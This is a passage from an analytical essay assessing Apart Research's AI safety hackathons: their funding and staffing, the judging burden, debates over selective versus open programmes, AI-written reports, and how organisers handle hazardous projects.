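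Kran also admitted mistakes. Apart had expected its funding to keep growing as it had from 2022 to 2024, and he thought it might have done better to stay at its mid-2024 size for longer. He also wished the team had spent more time in San Francisco and London, where it could have answered funders' doubts in person. This is awkward for an organisation whose main selling point is that people don't have to be in those cities, though it also supports Apart's complaint about how the field works.

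He had also been surprised by "how important anecdotes actually are" to funders, and the new campaign included dozens of personal stories. If stories bring in grants, a small organisation has little reason to spend staff time on a comparison group.

In this reply, Kran rejected the description of Apart as an undergraduate pipeline and said that most Sprint participants were graduate students or older. The evidence from individuals is more mixed. Four of the ten fellows from the METR Sprint were students. Among the supporters who commented on the appeal, Abby Lupi and Jeremias Ferrao described themselves as early in their careers, while Mindy Ng had come from industry.

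The budget is consistent with his other point, that Apart does much more than run hackathons. A Sprint is cheap, and donors were mostly paying for the staff who supported people afterwards. He wrote that between 9 and 15 of Apart's researchers had presented at each of the three latest major AI conferences.

Apart survived, but by November 2025 it had about four full-time staff, half the number in its spring budget. In a statement after the campaign, it said that Kran had become chairman of the board and was serving as interim chief executive while he helped look for a successor. He was also building Seldon, a for-profit sister organisation working on AI security.

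The Sprints still kept growing. In late 2024, Apart hoped to reach more than 2,000 participants and support over 200 fellows during 2025. It easily met the first target, as its total number of participants rose from about 2,100 to more than 5,000. But in its November appeal, Apart still put the number of fellows since the programme began at 105. Even if that figure was out of date, it almost certainly missed the second target by a wide margin. Apart wrote that it had more qualified applicants than it could support, and asked for $90,000 to hire another research project manager for the Studio and Fellowship.

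## Whether more beginners' work helps the field

Apart's fifth premise is that the field gains on balance. Sprints may find some good researchers, but they also produce hundreds of reports that somebody has to read, and they attract people the field may have no room for. Very little published criticism of this kind names Apart. One exception is Renan Araujo, who expressed doubts about the quality of Apart's output while donating to it. The more developed objections concern AI safety training programmes in general, and Apart itself pointed out the risk of hazardous projects.

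### The time of judges and organisers

At the 20 to 30 minutes per report that Apart suggested to Schipper, reading all 234 entries once would take 78 to 117 hours. The load has grown quickly. *Results from the AI x Democracy Research Sprint* (2024) lists four winners and 19 other entries, which one judge could have read in 8 to 12 hours.

Even the larger number is manageable if enough people share the reading. About 30 judges could cover the September event if each took eight projects, as Schipper did. Reading all 1,700 projects that Apart Research has counted since 2022 would take one person 14 to 21 weeks of full-time work, which is not much for four years of Sprints. How much research time is lost depends on who does the reading. In 2023 Araujo named Neel Nanda, a leading interpretability researcher, among the judges, and he could otherwise spend those hours on research. A single reading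 also gives a team only one opinion, and a second would double the time needed.

Organising a hackathon takes more time than judging one. *Running two AI Safety hackathon hubs in Mexico* (Montalvo, Valdivia et al., 2026) describes three months of preparation by six volunteer organisers. The weekend also needed 12 speakers, 12 judges, six mentors and six other volunteers, for 19 projects. Some people filled two roles, but that is still a lot of help per project. The organiser in Bogotá, who did the work on nights and weekends around a full-time job, concluded that the limit had been the organiser's own time, especially for helping people after the event, rather than talent or money.

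The best reply is that Apart saves other people time. In the comments on *Six-month support for a Program Manager*, Apart's 2023 funding request, Araujo wrote that his organisation could not have justified the work of devising good questions and finding speakers. He also pointed out that judges can assess projects from around the world together instead of repeating the work for every local event. Erin Robertson, who had hosted three of the hackathons in London, liked being able to offer technical material without putting much effort into mentoring.

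This argument is convincing for questions, starter material and judging, which Apart can prepare once for everyone. It is less convincing for mentoring. The Mexican organisers believed that support throughout the weekend kept teams improving their research questions instead of settling for demos. Central preparation also doesn't help with the later programmes. Unless Apart's staff grows too, a larger Sprint mostly adds to the number of people waiting for them.

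#### A smaller, selective hackathon

Prince and Josh, two interns at the start-up builder Entrepreneurs First, took the opposite approach, which they describe in *Hacking away at p(doom)*. More than 160 people registered for their AI security hackathon. The interns held calls with the most promising registrants and limited the event to about 30 people in a dozen teams. At Apart's rate, a judge could read a dozen reports in four to six hours.

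The interns' event lasted 12 hours because they had noticed diminishing returns beyond that, but Kran had found one day too short for research. Both may be right, since the interns were looking for potential company founders. Teams had to build something that was useful for safety and could attract venture capital, and the judges wanted to see live code. A research report also needs a literature search, a comparison and an account of what went wrong.

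The selective event saved judges' time partly by recruiting from people the field already knew. The interns advertised in AI safety chat groups and messaged people at AI labs and safety organisations. At one point they feared they had set the bar too high, and they filled the remaining places by contacting more people on LinkedIn. This is a sensible way to find founders, but it would have missed most of the students in Mérida and Guadalajara. One of Apart's staff advised the interns on running the event, so Apart evidently did not see it as a rival.

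### Whether late filters protect quality

A second worry is that rapid growth will dilute the field with weaker people and work. Ryan Kidd answers this worry in *AI safety undervalues founders*. Kidd helps run MATS, a selective programme that pairs new researchers with mentors. He mentions Apart only once in the piece, in a list of ten field-building organisations that he thinks get too little attention.

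Kidd replies that a field can admit many people at the start and be strict later. Funders can keep high standards for awarding grants, and second-stage programmes such as MATS can do the same for places. Forums can change their moderation if weak posts crowd out good ones. If all this fails, funders can slow growth by giving less money. He also doubts that growth must lower average quality, since most smart people do not yet work on AI safety. Even if the average fell, he would expect the total benefit to rise.

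Kidd credits his main critic in the comments, who had recently written *Paranoia: A Beginner's Guide*, with long experience at the Long-Term Future Fund. The critic thinks that late filters make every signal of ability less reliable, including for the people who deserve to get through. In this critic's view, many people whom a field attracts and then turns away feel that they deserve its money and positions, so they learn to look like what the selectors want or press for lower standards.

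He gave MATS itself as an example. He thought the quality of its median participant had fallen over several cohorts, and he said that by the end of the programme half the participants "couldn't really tell you why AI might be an existential risk at all".

Kidd said the claim about half the participants was incorrect. MATS had accepted 33% of applicants in summer 2022 and 4.3% in summer 2025, and he said mentors' ratings, coding scores and job placements had all improved. The critic replied that a falling acceptance rate is what his theory predicts, because it means more people are trying to get past the filter.

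Neither produced data that would settle this, and they were partly judging different skills. Kidd agreed that many mentors now care more about skill at running experiments than about knowledge of AI strategy, and he was happy with that. The critic puts little value on extra machine learning skill. MATS participants could have become better at running experiments and worse at explaining why the experiments matter, in which case each man would be right about the skill he had in mind.

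SPAR may be a more relevant comparison for Apart, since it is remote, part-time and without stipends, much like the original Apart Fellowship. Kidd said that SPAR had accepted about 300 people in its latest round, roughly three times as many as MATS. Although he strongly supports growth, he said he would bet that this more open programme has a significantly lower average research impact. Such programmes are also cheaper, so they may still be a good use of money.

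Selecting work late in the process protects only the stages that follow. Apart's strict selection at the end protects Fellowship places, and employers and funders can apply their own standards, but judges have to read the weak reports to filter them out. Peer review gives some protection to readers who stick to the published papers, but not to those who read the reports themselves. The submission form for Apart Research's December 2026 Sprint asks every team whether it wants to publish, so each team makes the first decision.

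Sprints seem less likely than longer programmes to create resentful outsiders, because an entrant who goes no further has lost a weekend rather than months. Kidd's critic had just published a post urging people to tell others "as early as possible" when something is not going to work out. A Sprint can give entrants this early warning if the judge's comments are candid and reach them. Schipper notes that Apart cannot send a team feedback if the assigned judge never files a review.

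His point about imitation applies more directly. When the report is the application and the marking scheme is public, entrants have every reason to write for the scheme. A public scheme is still fairer to newcomers, because insiders would find out what the judges wanted even if it were secret. But publishing it makes the judges' ability to recognise substance more important.

### Deadlines and easy problems

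John Wentworth (2024), an alignment researcher, argues in *The Field of AI Alignment* that the field rewards people for working on easy problems. He imagines two new researchers who join a programme such as MATS or AI Safety Camp, or get a short grant. He does not mention Apart.

Alice spends a few months on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting an AI system to report what it knows even when the evidence available to humans is misleading. She comes to understand why the problem is hard, correctly sees that she is getting nowhere, and moves to technical governance. Bob spends the same months on debate, in which AI systems argue with each other to help a human judge decide who is right. He produces some toy results and feels he is making progress, so he continues, and funders keep paying him. People can see that he has produced something, but they can't easily measure whether it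 makes AI safer. If this happens across a field, most people end up working on problems that yield results, whether or not those problems matter.

Wentworth assumes that most of the field already works this way, and many researchers would disagree. The selection argument does not depend on that assumption, and a 48-hour deadline strengthens it. Alice would need to understand a hard problem and write a report about it by Sunday, while Bob would have a graph to show. Apart's organisers also choose and narrow the questions before anyone signs up so that teams can finish, which removes many hard problems. If Bob's report then wins him a Fellowship, the same preference for easier problems carries over into several months of research.

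A good reply is that a weekend is a quick way to explore an idea. Wentworth's Bob spent months on toy results, whereas a Sprint team can drop an idea on Monday. Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues go further in their proposal for the April 2026 biosecurity hackathon, arguing that many independent attempts can show which problems are more tractable and where the field has blind spots. They planned a talk on the findings across all four tracks.

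More attempts by beginners could help with problems of moderate difficulty. If 20 teams attack the same question in different ways and three make progress, the next researcher learns where to start. But teams have to report their failures too, and prizes give them a reason to emphasise whatever succeeded. For the hardest problems, 20 failed attempts would show only that no team solved them in a weekend. Repeating the exercise would also add less each time if teams kept choosing the same convenient experiments.

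Apart could reduce the bias by giving a prize for the clearest explanation of why an approach fails. Alice would then have something to submit, though she would still need to reach the difficulty in two days.

Wentworth proposes recruiting people with more technical ability. He thinks that the hardest problems demand roughly the skill of a physicist with a doctorate and some research experience, that short training cannot replace years of study, and that university clubs have mostly supplied people below that level. Apart partly agrees, since it deliberately seeks experienced people from physics and other sciences. But a physicist with only a weekend has much the same reason as anyone else to pick an easy problem. Sprints may introduce suitable people to the field, but those people would have to do the work Wentworth wants after the sprint ends.

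### Reports written with AI

AI tools can now write code, run analyses and turn rough notes into fluent prose, so finishing a report takes less effort than it did when Apart began. The number of people per entry has fallen accordingly. The June 2024 deception Sprint had nine participants per final entry. The January 2026 manipulation Sprint had about seven, according to Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues. The September 2026 event had four sign-ups per entry, and some of those people presumably never took part.

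This could be because AI helped more people finish, but smaller teams, more local hubs or better preparation could also explain it. Three events are too few to separate these causes. Apart has not published an estimate of how much of the reports AI wrote.

Apart's submission form for December 2026 has no field for disclosing AI use, though teams also agree to separate submission terms. The ICLR conference requires papers to include a section on how the authors used AI. It holds authors responsible for their paper's contents, so a serious falsehood from a language model can lead to rejection without review.

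A ban on AI tools would make little sense for Sprints, because researchers use them in their normal work and some organisers encourage participants to do the same. Montalvo and colleagues began their weekend with a three-hour practice hackathon supported by Cursor, which makes an AI code editor. *AI safety undervalues founders* also carries the note "Coauthored with ChatGPT".

Disclosing AI use would help judges understand what they are reading, but it would not tell them whose ideas they are judging. Tim Camerlinck disclosed that the AI model Claude had helped polish his entry for an essay contest on Manifund. After the organisers filtered it out, he publicly protested that the voice and the framework were his own. Neither an outsider nor a judge with half an hour and a PDF can easily check such a claim.

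A report written with AI can still show whether its authors chose a sensible comparison, noticed a suspicious result and understood the limits of their evidence, although AI can produce plausible versions of these too. Talking to the authors is a better test. Daniel Hernández, a mentor in Guadalajara, said that by the final presentations teams "could point to where their solution broke" and explain what they had assumed. Those are the right things to look for, though he was not a neutral judge because he had worked with the teams all weekend.

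This would take Apart little time. Ten-minute conversations with each team in the top fifth of the September Sprint would have taken about eight hours in total, at most a tenth of the time needed to read every entry. A recorded presentation is weaker evidence because nobody can ask the speaker questions.

Such conversations may also help identify the people the field will need. Kidd expects AI to increasingly replace or supplement "Iterators", researchers whose strength is running experiments, and thinks mentors may then care more about strategic understanding. If so, a Sprint that mainly rewards competent experiments would select for a skill that is becoming less valuable.

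### Hazardous projects

Open events can also produce work that helps someone cause harm. In its 2023 request, Apart Research said that people might use the research for illegal activities, or that the research might make AI systems more capable. Apart said that it marked and retracted unsafe projects and discussed with the teams how to proceed. It reported two major cases by then but did not describe them.

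Two cases among 168 projects is just over 1%, and at that rate Apart's 1,700 projects would have included about 20. This estimate is very rough, because Apart did not define "major" and some themes are far more dangerous than others. Still, staff could handle the problem case by case in 2023, but the present scale calls for a regular procedure.

In 2024, Apart Research's *Demonstrate and evaluate risks from AI to society*, the invitation to the democracy Sprint, warned that publishing projects carelessly could itself be a risk. It encouraged teams to propose concrete countermeasures and said that Apart follows a Responsible Disclosure Policy for all its events and research. The program that wrote fake comments to federal agencies came from this Sprint. The demonstration was useful because the method worked, but for the same reason, someone could have used it to flood an agency with comments.

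The 2026 biosecurity hackathon had stricter safeguards. Reviewers were to check every submission for hazardous information before publication, and the organisers would withhold any code or data that would make misuse easier. The event also included a session on responsible disclosure. Most importantly, the organisers rejected proposed tracks in which teams would have directly tested the weaknesses of biosafety measures.

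Choosing safer topics is the most reliable of these measures, because it works before anyone has produced anything dangerous. Review before publication is the next most reliable, but Apart can only control what it publishes. Team members keep their files and what they have learned, and can post the work elsewhere. Retraction is the least reliable, because others may already have copied the project.

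A Sprint gives collaborators, mentors and a prepared question to people Apart has not vetted, which could help someone who wants to do harm. Such a person does not need a Sprint, though, and nobody would review their work at home. The risk seems acceptable for most themes. For biosecurity and offensive hacking, a selective event with restricted material would be safer, even though it would exclude some of the unknown talent Apart hopes to find.
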